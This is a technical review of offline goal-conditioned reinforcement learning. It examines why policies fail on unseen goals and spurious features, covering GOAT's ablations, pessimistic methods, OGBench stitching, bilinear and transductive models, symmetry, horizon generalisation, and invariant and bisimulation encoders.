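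Advantage weights and data selection account for 33 of the 46 points between plain imitation and GOAT. They narrow the expert estimation gap in Theorem 3.1, meaning the policy copies better actions regardless of the goal. The disagreement weight, the only component meant to counter the shift itself, adds 4.5 points. Adding the components in a different order could change these numbers, but the disagreement weight would probably still contribute less than the other two combined.

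The choice of value function matters more than the disagreement weight. When Yang and colleagues replaced the action-value networks with state-value networks, which take only the state and goal as input, success fell from 67.9 to 51.4 per cent on unseen tasks, but only from 90.3 to 87.8 per cent on familiar ones. The largest drop was in lifting an object to an unfamiliar height, where success fell from 71.9 to 17.5 per cent.

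One likely reason is that the action-value version evaluates the policy's own action, so its estimates change as the policy improves. A state-value network trained on recorded transitions estimates how well the data-collecting policy would do, random actions included, which makes it a poorer standard for judging actions. This does not explain why performance drops so much more on unseen goals, and neither does Theorem 3.1, since d₁ is the same for both versions. State-value networks also do not always do worse. On the robotic hand's unseen goals, they did slightly better than standard GOAT when combined with a different weighting formula (43.1 per cent against 38.4).

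### What the disagreement weight measures

The 4.5 points gained from the disagreement weight are weak evidence for density reweighting, because disagreement also tracks things other than density. When Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 relabelled examples by weight, the highly weighted ones tended to have goals far from the current position, and the policy imitated them less accurately. Unseen goals are usually further away than familiar ones, so extra practice on long pushes could help even if density played no role.

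Another of their experiments suggests the same conclusion. Turning on an optional weight in WGCSL that favours nearby goals lowered success on unseen tasks from 62.1 to 59.5 per cent and left success on familiar tasks almost unchanged. The obvious control would be to weight pairs by distance alone and compare the result with GOAT, but they do not list this experiment.

Some evidence also supports the density explanation. In the plane, the value networks agreed more about goals near the training goals, as they should if disagreement reflects low density. Yang and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights and treats large copying errors as a sign of unfamiliar input. With this measure, which does not depend on value estimates, GOAT reached 66.0 per cent on unseen tasks, compared with 62.1 for WGCSL and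 67.9 for standard GOAT, so most of the gain remained. However, unfamiliar inputs may also be the distant ones, so the result does not rule out distance as the explanation.

Yang and colleagues chose the strength k separately for each task group from four values, and they describe it as "unstable for different tasks". When they added expectile regression, the chosen value changed in all nine groups. Some of GOAT's lead over WGCSL may therefore come from picking the best of several runs. A designer who does not know the test goals would also struggle to choose k, because success on familiar goals differs by only about two points between WGCSL and GOAT. Using seven value networks instead of five also noticeably reduced success on unseen tasks, to 65.3 per cent.

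### Does pessimism block generalisation?

Yang and colleagues argue that pessimism keeps an agent from reaching unseen goals, because a learner that assigns low value to whatever the data do not cover tends to stay where the data are. Their plane experiment fits this. CQL trained on the ten clean trajectories reached 1 per cent of the goals at radius 20, and no penalty strength they tried raised that above 9 per cent. In two of the robot tasks, they also mapped which goals each agent could reach from a fixed start, and most of CQL's successes were inside the training region.

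Their results for MSG, another pessimistic method, suggest that the amount of pessimism matters. MSG trains several value networks and subtracts a multiple c of their standard deviation from their average estimate. As c increased from 1 to 5, success on unseen tasks rose slightly, from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent. At c = 7 it fell to 39.4 per cent, even though success on familiar tasks continued to rise.

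Comparing CQL with the same method without its penalty contradicts the strong version of the claim. Setting the penalty to zero gives DDPG with relabelling, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, which reached 23.7 per cent on unseen tasks, against 46.5 per cent for CQL. Without a penalty, the value network can greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from its training data, and the policy then picks those actions. In the plane, too, CQL reached 75 per cent of the radius-20 goals with fifty noisy trajectories, against 16 per cent for DDPG.

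CQL's overall average is also low because it never learned some of the tasks. On the sliding and hand tasks it reached between 2 and 44 per cent of the familiar goals, so it had little ability to carry over to unseen ones. On the other six task groups, it averaged 92 per cent on familiar goals and 64 per cent on unseen ones. IQL also dropped 28 points on those groups, while GOAT dropped about 20.

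The Pick Left-Right group is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim. CQL averaged 86.1 per cent across the group and 84.1 per cent on its three unseen tasks, where IQL averaged 68.7 and GOAT 90.3. CQL's lead over GoFAR in the overall averages is less informative, because GoFAR ran without relabelling. When Yang and colleagues added relabelling, GoFAR's success on unseen goals rose by a large margin.

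GOAT is itself conservative about actions, since it imitates only those in the dataset and its best version uses expectile regression to keep value estimates low. Adding CQL's penalty to WGCSL did not help, whereas adding expectile regression raised success on unseen tasks by 3 points. The evidence thus supports a narrower conclusion than Yang and colleagues draw. Heavy penalties can limit an agent to familiar goals, especially when the dataset is small and clean, but some pessimism about actions makes the agent more likely to reach unfamiliar ones.

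### New goals and new routes in later benchmarks

Much of the later work on offline goal-reaching uses OGBench, a benchmark by Park and colleagues with 85 datasets and five preset start-goal pairs per task. Few of its tasks resemble the half-empty table. In the maze tasks, the data-collecting policy travelled between random places all over the maze, so the test goals are in areas the dataset covers.

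The maze datasets called "stitch" withhold long trajectories. Each trajectory spans at most four cells of the maze, so the agent has to combine as many as eight of them to reach a distant goal. This tests whether the agent can find new routes to familiar places, which is difficult even for HIQL, the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues compared. HIQL chooses intermediate subgoals on the way to the final goal. With a simulated four-legged robot in the large maze, its success rate was 91 per cent when trained on full-length trajectories and 67 per cent when trained on short ones. In the giant maze, it fell from 65 to 2 per cent.

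Other OGBench tasks test new combinations, as in condition (c). In one, an arm presses buttons in a grid, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest grid has about 17 million configurations, so no dataset could include more than a small share of them. In another task, the arm rearranges cubes. IQL solved 68 per cent of the test cases with one cube, 40 per cent with two, 3 per cent with three and none with four. Part of that decline occurs because more cubes require longer sequences of moves, so it does not measure the effect of new combinations alone.

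The phrase "unseen goal" can obscure this difference. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) states the aim of offline goal-conditioned learning as finding the best policy even for state–goal pairs "whose combination is unseen during training". A start at one end of a maze and a goal at the other fit that description, even though the agent has data from both places. This is still covariate shift in the pair (s, g), and the pair may lie outside the training support. But the dataset contains the pieces of a solution, whereas a dataset of right-hand pushes contains nothing that ends on the left.

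Current methods often fail on goals that the data do cover. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for 13 methods on OGBench's large point maze, where their average success rates ranged from 4 to 71 per cent. For one of the five preset goals, 11 of the 13 succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time.

Test-time training shows that part of the trouble is a poor fit to the existing data. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that briefly retrains the agent during an episode. It finds recorded trajectory segments that start near the agent's current state, keeps those that look most promising for the current goal, and takes a few training steps on them. After a fixed number of actions, it restores the original policy and repeats the process. Average success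 across seven OGBench datasets rose from 22 to 56 per cent for plain imitation, from 39 to 61 for IQL, and from 87 to 91 for SAW, a stronger recent method.

In one of the point-maze datasets, imitation improved from 5 to 78 per cent, although the data already contained full demonstrations for every test pair. The original policy had failed to learn from those demonstrations, and unfamiliar goals or routes cannot explain that failure. Bagatella and colleagues note that their method relies on data related to the agent's state and goal. If a block must go left, the method could find segments near the block's current position but none that reach the goal.

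Another approach changes how the policy receives the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from every other state, instead of by its coordinates or image. A short learned vector approximates this list of distances. With one standard learning method, average success on 13 OGBench tasks rose from 34 to 41 per cent. Success rose from 35 to 60 per cent on moving two cubes, but fell from 52 to 46 per cent in the large point maze.

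Their experiment with "out-of-distribution goals" adds random noise to the usual test goals. The new representation held up better than raw goals did, but a slightly distorted familiar goal is a much milder test than a goal in a region without data. For a left-hand goal, the network that produces the vector would have to extrapolate too. On two button puzzles with camera images, policies that received the raw goal image solved 22 and 65 per cent of cases, while policies using any of the five learned representations solved none. Park, Mann and Levine attribute this to processing the goal image separately from the current image. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines how a policy should combine such a representation with the current state.

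Two experiments from 2025 leave a whole region out of the training data. *RAD* (2025) removes every trajectory that enters the bottom-right part of a maze, then starts the agent there. Its method, which retrieves promising target states from the dataset, was more robust than the alternatives, but this tests unseen starts rather than unseen goals.

*DiSA-IQL* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated soft snake robot only on targets to its left, then tests it on targets to both sides. The robot's input gives the target's position relative to its head, but targets on the right are still new because the robot must bend and travel in directions that are not in the training data.

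DiSA-IQL adds a penalty to IQL for state–action pairs with few examples in the dataset, so it is also relevant to the dispute about pessimism. He and colleagues report that it outperformed plain imitation, CQL and ordinary IQL on both familiar and unseen targets. On familiar targets, it succeeded every time, against 99.2 per cent for imitation, 93.3 for IQL and 65.8 for CQL. The extra pessimism did not prevent generalisation to unseen targets here, but the penalty is mild. Its strength declines to zero during training, and it is proportional to (log N)/N for a pair that occurs N times, so a pair that occurs only once gets no penalty.

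## What lets a policy act well on goals its data never covered?

Reweighting the data cannot add left-hand pushes to it, and Theorem 3.1 gives no guarantee when training and test goals do not overlap. Any success on the left therefore depends on how the learned function extrapolates.

Two policies can fit the same training data perfectly and still act differently on an unseen goal. In the moving-point task that Yang and colleagues used, the best action is g − s, the goal minus the current position, capped at 1 in each dimension. Suppose the point starts at the centre of a circle of radius 10, all the training goals lie on the upper half of the circle, and the new goal is at (0, −10). A policy that memorises positions might copy the action for the nearest training goal, which is either (10, 0) or (−10, 0), and move the point sideways. A policy that computes g − s gets (0, −10), caps it to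 (0, −1) and moves the point straight down.

Giving a network g − s in place of the raw coordinates only partly solves the problem. If every training trajectory runs outwards from the centre to the upper half, no recorded move goes down, so a downward difference is an unfamiliar input and a flexible network could respond to it in any way. If the rule is instead linear up to the cap, two uncapped moves in different directions determine all its coefficients, and therefore its response to downward differences too. The table task is easier in this respect because pushes within the right half go in all directions, so the data contain leftward differences even though they contain no left-hand positions.

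The difference is also enough to guide the policy only in open space. Near the edge of a table, a push that is slightly too long sends the block to the floor, so the policy should push more carefully there than in the middle, even when the displacement is the same.

### Separating the action from the goal

An ordinary value network receives the state, action and goal together and can combine them in any way. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear value networks*, restrict it to a dot product of two vectors,

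Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · φ(s, g).

Here f is meant to capture what the action does in the current state, while φ is meant to capture which way the goal lies. Suppose that, in one state, training has covered action A with goal A and action B with goal B. An ordinary network may still be wrong about action A with goal B. In the bilinear network, both vectors needed for this combination have already had some training.

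The state enters both factors because the useful direction can depend on where the agent is. An earlier design used φ(g), which depends only on the goal. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the useful direction changes from place to place but φ(g) does not, so f has to account for the wall without information about the goal. In experiments, the earlier design and two other groupings of the inputs all did worse than f(s, a) · φ(s, g).

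To test learning on new goals, Hong and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated arm on goals in one half of its workspace, or on goals near the centre, and then continued training on the other half or on distant goals. They turned off hindsight relabelling during the first stage so that no test goals could enter the training data. The bilinear agent learned the new goals faster than the ordinary agent at pushing, sliding, and picking and placing. It learned sliding faster even though it started with a lower success rate on one side of the workspace, 48 per cent against 81.

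Because the agents practised on the new goals, these results show faster adaptation and are only weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a first attempt. When Hong and colleagues froze f during the second stage, the agent still did better than the ordinary one but levelled off below the full version, so the network had evidently not learned an f that works equally well for every goal. The factorisation also gives φ no information about a goal it never trained on, so for a left-hand goal φ has to extrapolate just as an ordinary network would.

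### Filling in a missing combination

To combine two familiar factors correctly, a policy must fill in the missing entries of a table. In the following table, each row is a goal g, each column is a block position s, and each cell contains the displacement g − s in centimetres. The data cover every cell except the last.

| | Block at 0 | Block at 10 | Block at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at 10 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
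| Goal at 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Goal at 40 | 40 | 30 | ? |

Without a further assumption, the missing cell could contain anything. One such assumption is that the table has rank 2, which means that each cell is the dot product of two numbers for its row and two for its column, here (g, 1) and (1, −s). In the two complete rows, the third column equals three times the second minus twice the first. Under this assumption, the last row must follow the same pattern, so the missing value is 3 × 30 − 2 × 40 = 10, which is correct.

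For a table divided into four blocks, with the lower-right block M₂₂ missing, the general formula is

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂,

with a generalised inverse if M₁₁ has no ordinary one. In the example, M₁₁ is the two-by-two block at the upper left.

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study this situation, in which each row and column is familiar but some pairs are not. They point out that the answer is unique only if M₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table. For example, if we delete the row for the goal at 10 and the column for the block at 10, M₁₁ becomes the single number 20, which has rank 1. A table of rank 2 could then have any value in the missing cell. A learner that wrongly assumed rank 1 would fill in 40 × (−10) / 20 = −20 and move the block 20 cm in the wrong direction.

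Real data usually contain a few strong patterns and a long tail of weaker ones, so they rarely have an exact rank. Earlier theory for missing blocks required either an exact rank or a sharp drop in pattern strength, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues allow a gradual decline. If the strength of the i-th pattern falls at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ), fitting the two factors in the ordinary way has a useful guarantee when γ is above 3, provided the fitted factors are well conditioned, meaning roughly that none of their directions is close to vanishing. A two-stage procedure that ensures this conditioning works for any γ above 0.

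This theory keeps the covariate-shift assumption and adds a second, that every feature that matters in the missing block also appears in M₁₁. An obstacle that blocks only one of the missing routes violates the second assumption. It changes the correct action in M₂₂ but leaves every observed cell unchanged, so a learner could not infer the obstacle from the table.

New start–goal pairs in a maze are missing cells of this kind, and so are new pairs of block targets in condition (c). A left-hand goal is harder because its row is empty, and no assumption about rank is enough to fill it.

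### Turning a new goal into a new combination

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a new input as a familiar input plus a difference, so that an unfamiliar input can become a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose the familiar goals all lie on the right half of the table, from 0 to 50 cm from the midline. A goal at −20 cm is unfamiliar, but it can be described as the familiar position 10 plus a difference of −30. That difference is also familiar, because it leads from 40 to 10. Only the combination of 10 and −30 is new, because it leads off the right half.

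In the method Netanyahu and colleagues call bilinear transduction, the model is trained to predict the output for each example from a second example, called the anchor, and the difference between the two. The prediction is again a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the difference and the other from the anchor. At test time, the method picks an anchor whose difference from the new input is close to a difference that occurred in training. For imitation, the anchor is a whole demonstration, and the model converts each of the demonstration's states into an action for the new goal.

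They prove a guarantee under three assumptions. The training pairs of anchor and difference must cover every block of the table but one, the correct output must really be a dot product of this form, and the familiar block must involve all the dimensions of the two vectors. If the training error is small enough, then

test error ≤ training error × κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴).

Here κ measures how well the training data cover the three familiar blocks, M is the largest output, and σ measures how strongly the weakest dimension shows up in the familiar block. Since κ is at least 3 and M is at least σ, the factor is at least 585. That is large, but it multiplies the training error, so a more accurate fit on the right half guarantees a more accurate one on the left. By contrast, the distance d₁ in Theorem 3.1 is a fixed addition, which a more accurate fit does not reduce.

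One of their experiments is very close to condition (a). A simulated arm learned from demonstrations to push an object to goals with a horizontal coordinate between 0 and 0.3, and was tested on goals between −0.3 and 0. The object ended an average of 0.02 from the goal with bilinear transduction and 0.258 with an ordinary network. The demonstrator's error was 0.012. A network that received the anchor and the difference but could combine them freely had an error of 0.159, so most of the improvement depended on combining them through a dot product.

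When the arm only had to move its gripper to a point, a plain linear model and transduction each had an error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary network. This fits the example of the moving point, where a nearly linear rule is correct everywhere.

The method also helped when the physics changed in a way the policy could observe, much like condition (e) with a friction reading. The agent had to move a slider on a table to strike a ball and roll it to a fixed target, and the policy received the ball's mass as an input. After training on masses from 60 to 130, the error on masses from 5 to 15 was 0.149 with transduction and 0.469 with an ordinary network.

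Transduction has a limited range. The right half of the table is 50 cm wide, so no two goals in it differ by more than 50 cm, and from any anchor there, transduction cannot reach a goal beyond −50. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit when they fitted simple curves. Their predictions stayed accurate past the edge of the training data for a distance about equal to the data's width.

Transduction predicted repeating curves well but did much worse on polynomials. The paper attributes the success to symmetries that produce a low rank, but polynomials have a low rank too. For example, with anchor x′ and difference Δ, (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ² is a sum of only three products. A more likely explanation for the failure is that some of these products vary little over the familiar block, so σ is small and small errors grow.

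Two further assumptions matter for robots. Subtracting one input from another must give something meaningful, which is true of coordinates but not of raw camera images. The new region must also follow the same pattern as the old one. If an obstacle stands on the left half, no combination of right-hand anchors and differences contains information about it. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) brings the method to offline reinforcement learning and interprets transduction as a special case of compositional generalisation.

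### Using a known symmetry

A designer who knows that the two halves of the table work alike can build translation symmetry into the policy. The policy then takes the same action when the gripper, block and goal all move by the same amount. Each push on the right determines the matching push on the left, and the learner doesn't have to discover the pattern.

Building a symmetry into a network helps only with changes that the symmetry covers. Netanyahu and colleagues tested a network with built-in rotation and translation symmetry on predicting where to grasp mugs, bottles and teapots. It handled new orientations, but its error rose significantly when the objects changed size.

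MDP homomorphisms express this idea for whole tasks. A homomorphism maps each state s to an abstract state Z(s), and each action a to an abstract action Ā_s(a), in a way that preserves the task. In an environment without randomness, this means that

- if action a leads from s to s′, the abstract action leads from Z(s) to Z(s′), and
- both actions earn the same reward.

An optimal policy for the abstract task then gives an optimal policy for the original. For the moving point, replacing each pair of position and goal by the difference g − s is a homomorphism. It merges all pairs with the same difference, so learning what to do for one of them is enough. The first condition fails at a table edge, where the same push can slide one block to its goal and send another off the table, even though both had the same displacement left.

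Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues learn such a mapping from images in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020). They train an encoder and a transition model together, so that the predicted next abstract state is close to the encoding of the real next state and far from the encodings of other states. They then encode a sample of recorded states and plan over them with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. A new goal only changes which abstract state is rewarded, so the agent needs no further training.

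One of their experiments separates new images from new goals. The agent had to shift a picture of a piece of clothing to a target position on a seven-by-seven grid. All the training goals lay left of centre, and the new goals lay right of centre. Van der Pol and colleagues compared their planner with a goal-conditioned policy that learned by trial and error. The average numbers of steps were:

| Images | Goals | Goal-conditioned policy | Planner |
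|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 4.82 | 5.07 |
| New | Familiar | 4.75 | 5.69 |
| Familiar | New | 9.67 | 5.27 |
| New | New | 8.17 | 5.63 |

New pictures did not affect the goal-conditioned policy, but new goal positions roughly doubled its average number of steps, so its difficulty came from the new goals and not from recognising the clothing. But the results varied widely between runs, and the policy did not fail completely, since planners trained to reconstruct images needed about 50 to 65 steps. The effect was stronger in another task, where the agent learned to fetch a key and then had to fetch either a key or an envelope. The goal-conditioned policy's average rose from 10 steps to 38, while the planner's stayed between 8 and 9.

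The agent had visited the new clothing positions during training, though never as goals, so hindsight relabelling could have turned them into training goals. The planner also needs data that covers the goal positions, because it plans over states from its own dataset. If that dataset contained only right-hand pushes, the planner would have no abstract states for the left half of the table.

### From short distances to long ones

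A goal can also be new because it is further away than any training goal, although all the ground in between is familiar. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their answer centres on planning invariance. A policy has this property if it chooses the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way there:

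π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

A policy can act well on goals its data never covered by using a learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), where s is the current state, g is the goal and w is any other state. The distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back, so d is a quasimetric. The policy takes the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal.

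Their theorem is that, in an environment without randomness, such a policy is optimal for all starts and goals if it is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart. In the proof, a goal less than 2c away has a waypoint less than c away. The policy takes the same action for both, so it acts correctly for the goal too. Repeating the argument extends the range to 4c, then 8c, and so on.

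In practice, a policy loses some accuracy each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the share of successes that survives a doubling. They call the policy's reach infinite when η is at least 0.5, because the sum of its success rates over all distances then has no limit. This standard is generous, since with η = 0.5 only about 3 per cent of attempts succeed after five doublings. The best method in their simple navigation task had an η of about 0.8, which would leave about 33 per cent.

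In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on goals at most 10 metres away and tested on more distant ones. No method generalised perfectly. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, a network with a built-in triangle inequality kept more of its success at longer distances than a standard network did.

The theorem assumes that the policy already succeeds at every short trip, everywhere, and Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unseen states. Symmetry needs nearly the opposite conditions. An obstacle doesn't affect the theorem's guarantee if the training data include short trips around it, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the left half has no data. Translation symmetry can fill in that half, but it gives wrong actions if there is an obstacle there.

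*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) presents horizon generalisation as a complementary view of stitching, which means reaching new combinations of familiar states and goals. OGBench's "stitch" datasets test both. In *MSPR*'s (2026) comparison, QRL, which learns a quasimetric distance function, reached 80 per cent of goals in a medium-sized point maze but 59 per cent with a four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze. HIQL, which uses subgoals, reached 93 per cent with the robot and was the strongest method in all five environments. Explicit subgoals thus still have an advantage over a learned distance function, even though such a function should make them unnecessary.

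Another approach is to generate the missing combinations as training data. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes a state and an action and generates a state the agent might occupy a random number of steps later. The model's training targets include both recorded states and its own predictions from later states, so where recorded trajectories meet, it can start from a state on one and generate a state on another. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded action with the generated state as its goal. The model supplies half of the policy's training goals, and the rest come from the data.

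Average success in four point mazes rose from 31 to 79 per cent, and in the largest maze from 0 to 54. A control model that learned only from futures within single trajectories raised the average to 37 per cent, so the improvement came from new combinations and not simply from more examples. On tasks with cubes and buttons, where each training trajectory contained one pick-and-place or button press, success rose from 13 to 52 per cent. The same policy without imagined goals reached 44 per cent when it trained on the original, longer trajectories. Combining moves of separate objects also depends on how the objects affect one another, which factored MDPs model.

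Lawson and colleagues define their test goals as states that a mixture of the recorded behaviours could reach. In the half-table dataset, no recorded push crosses the midline, so joining recorded pushes never reaches a goal on the left half of the table.

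## When is the cause a spurious feature rather than an unfamiliar goal?

An arm can also fail at familiar goals, as in condition (b), where the table's colour stops tracking the goal's side. To separate this failure from failure on an unfamiliar goal, let u be the part of the input that determines the right action (the positions of the arm, block and goal) and b the part that does not (the colour). The input distribution then splits into

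P(x) = P(u) P(b | u).

A left-hand goal changes P(u). Condition (b) changes P(b | u) but not P(u). The expert's action depends only on u, so both changes count as covariate shift.

### New values and broken correlations

Researchers use the term "spurious feature" for two different changes in P(b | u). One is a new value, such as a red table top after training on blue and grey ones. The colour need not have predicted anything in training. If the policy fails, it is because nothing in training determined how its network responds to red. The other change is a broken correlation between familiar colours and goals. For example, blue appeared with near-side goals in training and now appears with far-side goals too. In this case colour did predict the goal's position in training, so the policy could learn to rely on it.

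The two causes also need different remedies. Training on tables of many colours should help when the table's colour is new, but it does not help with a broken correlation if each added colour also appears with only one side.

A change in P(b | u) is harmless to a policy that ignores the colour. The spurious-feature account adds a claim about the policy, namely that for some positions u, changing only the colour changes the action:

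π(a | u, blue) ≠ π(a | u, grey).

Unlike covariate shift, which describes what changed in the data, the spurious-feature account describes what the policy learned to use. An engineer can check this account without knowing the test distribution, by recolouring the table while keeping a familiar goal.

### A colour that matches 95 per cent of the time

In condition (b) as first described, colour and side always matched in training. Suppose instead that they match in 95 per cent of training cases and 5 per cent of test cases, with half the goals on each side. Blue tables and near-side goals are then each as common at test as in training, and only the pairing of colour and side changes. A policy that picks the side from the colour is right in 95 per cent of training cases and 5 per cent of test cases, whereas a policy that reads the goal is always right.

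Since the goal is in the input, the colour adds no information, and a flexible network with unlimited data would learn to use the goal. With limited data, it may rely on colour instead, because colour can be easier to extract than position, especially from a camera image, and relying on it increases the loss on only 50 examples in 1,000.

Importance weighting can correct this shift. Matching examples get a weight of 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, and mismatched ones get 0.95/0.05 = 19. The mean squared weight is about 18, so 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 55 unweighted ones. The 50 mismatched examples provide nearly all of that effective sample. A designer who doesn't know the test proportions could aim for equal shares of matched and mismatched cases, with weights of about 0.53 and 10. This leaves about 190 effective examples, and colour then gives the right answer only half the time.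 But the designer has to know that colour is the feature to balance.

Like a left-hand goal, a mismatched pair has no finite weight if the training correlation is perfect, so finite weights do not mark the boundary between spurious features and unfamiliar goals. A better test is whether the shift disappears when the designer deletes the irrelevant feature from the input:

| Change at test | d₁ | Do finite weights exist? | Does deleting the colour remove the shift? |
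|---|---|---|---|
| All table tops are red | 2 | No | Yes |
| Colour matches in 5% of cases, down from 95% | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Colour matches in 50% of cases, down from 100% | 1 | No | Yes |
| All goals are on the left | 2 | No | No |

The distance d₁ is larger for the 95 per cent example than for the perfect correlation, even though only the 95 per cent example has training data for the mismatched pairs. This is because d₁ measures how much probability has moved, whether or not the training data cover the place it moved to.

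Hindsight relabelling can supply some of the missing pairs of table colour and goal. For example, a block may cross the near side of a grey table on its way to the far side. Relabelling the trajectory with those near-side positions as goals pairs the grey table with near-side goals.

### Learning one code for every background

Colour is easy to delete when it is a separate number, but in a camera image it is mixed with everything else. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) train an encoder to remove such features. In a goal-conditioned block MDP, an underlying state s and a nuisance factor b produce the observation x^e(s, b) in environment e. For a camera above the table, s would be the positions of the arm and block, and b would include the colour, lighting and background. The nuisance factor may change over time but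 never affects s. Each observation can come from only one state, so the image contains all the state information the policy needs.

Their guarantee adapts the class-based bound of Ben-David and colleagues, so it applies covariate-shift theory to a spurious feature. Compared with an optimal policy that ignores b, a learned policy loses at most

training error + λ + δ + distance to the new environment.

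Here δ is the largest class divergence between any two training environments. λ measures how far the single best policy in the class for the training environments is from the optimal one across training and test environments together.

Han and colleagues aim for what they call perfect alignment. An encoder Φ has this property if, for any two environments e and e′,

Φ(x^e(s)) = Φ(x^e′(s′)) if and only if s = s′.

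Perfect alignment in the training environments removes δ and the training part of λ, but it does not guarantee a small distance to the new environment. An encoder that encodes blue and grey the same way may still encode red differently.

To learn such an encoder, the agent needs observations of the same states against different backgrounds. Han and colleagues get these by recording a sequence of actions in one environment and replaying it in the others. If the environments are nearly deterministic and start alike, the arm and block pass through the same states in each. Matching only the average encoding of everything the agent sees in each environment fails if the agent visits different states in each.

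Two losses then train the encoder, alongside the usual image-reconstruction losses. One is the squared difference between the average encodings of replayed observations from two environments, after a random expansion into more features. Giving every observation the same code would reduce this loss to zero, so the other loss rewards the encoder for keeping the codes of randomly chosen observations apart.

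The experiments used a simulated arm, three training environments, and test environments with new backgrounds, desk surfaces and object appearances. On a door-opening task, the average error in the door's angle was 0.194 for the baseline, the existing method Skew-Fit, and 0.106 with alignment. An oracle trained directly on a single environment had an error of 0.057. Alignment therefore closed about 64 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, and between 53 and 63 per cent on the other three tasks. The aligned agent's door error averaged 0.058 in its own training environments, although it varied widely between runs, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the new environments.

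Replayed data made up only 15 per cent of the total, but the method learned poorly without it, even in the training environments. An offline learner cannot collect such data, because someone has to run the same actions again in front of another background.

These experiments tested new values of the nuisance factor and did not test broken correlations, but the same procedure should help with condition (b). If the arm replays its pushes on blue and grey tables and the encoder gives both the same code, the policy cannot use the colour, no matter how strongly colour and goal are correlated.

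### Grouping tasks by their consequences

Bisimulation identifies irrelevant features without replaying actions. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Bisimulation resembles the MDP homomorphisms discussed earlier, except that it matches each action only with itself. Recolouring the table changes neither rewards nor movements, so the blue and grey versions of a state are bisimilar.

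The rewards depend on the goal, so Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare pairs of state and goal. Exact equivalence is too strict for continuous states, and they use a distance instead:

d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(s₁′, s₂′).

The rewards r and next states s′ result from the policy's own actions, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The policy's values for two state-goal pairs differ by at most d. One encoder, φ(s, g), learns to reproduce the distances d. A second encoder, ψ, represents single states so that ψ(g) − ψ(s) approximates φ(s, g). An agent can then transfer a task between scenes, so that after being shown one drawer closing, it can try to close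 a different one.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested the encoders offline on simulated tasks with drawers and buttons, with and without unrelated video playing in the background. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer with video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53 | 45 | 44 | 32 |
| Image reconstruction (VAE) | 46 | 26 | 52 | 12 |
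| None (raw pixels) | 48 | 26 | 12 | 14 |

Bisimulation helped most when the images contained details irrelevant to the task. Without the distracting video, an encoder trained to reconstruct its images did better than bisimulation on the button-and-drawer task.

The distance depends on the policy, which makes the method circular. If the policy already follows the colour, it pushes differently on blue and grey tables and earns different rewards, so the distance treats colour as relevant. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that such a policy-dependent distance filters out noise when the policy itself ignores the noise. A perfect correlation is also a problem because no training example then has a near-side goal on a grey table, so the loss never compares that pair with its blue counterpart.

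Luo and colleagues also compared five methods based on such distances in 370 task configurations, which tested various distractions rather than correlations. Two simpler methods performed surprisingly well: SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds the prediction of rewards and next states. Training the encoder with the distance loss alone improved the removal of noise only marginally. The best method on non-image tasks succeeded largely because it normalised its features and predicted its own next representation.

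Han and colleagues had already found that two bisimulation methods did worse than Skew-Fit on all four of their tasks, even though the methods received the true distance to the goal as a reward. They suspect this happened because the methods define similarity for a single reward function, while each goal has a different one. Comparing state–goal pairs avoids this limitation, but the circularity remains.

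### Correlations that the policy creates

A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the right action can also arise from the agent's own habits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must remember it, because it shows which of two cells at the far end gives a reward. A trained agent takes an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still succeed.

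Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from experience gathered by its current policy, could no longer choose the correct cell. They had encountered the signal and every location before, but not in this combination.

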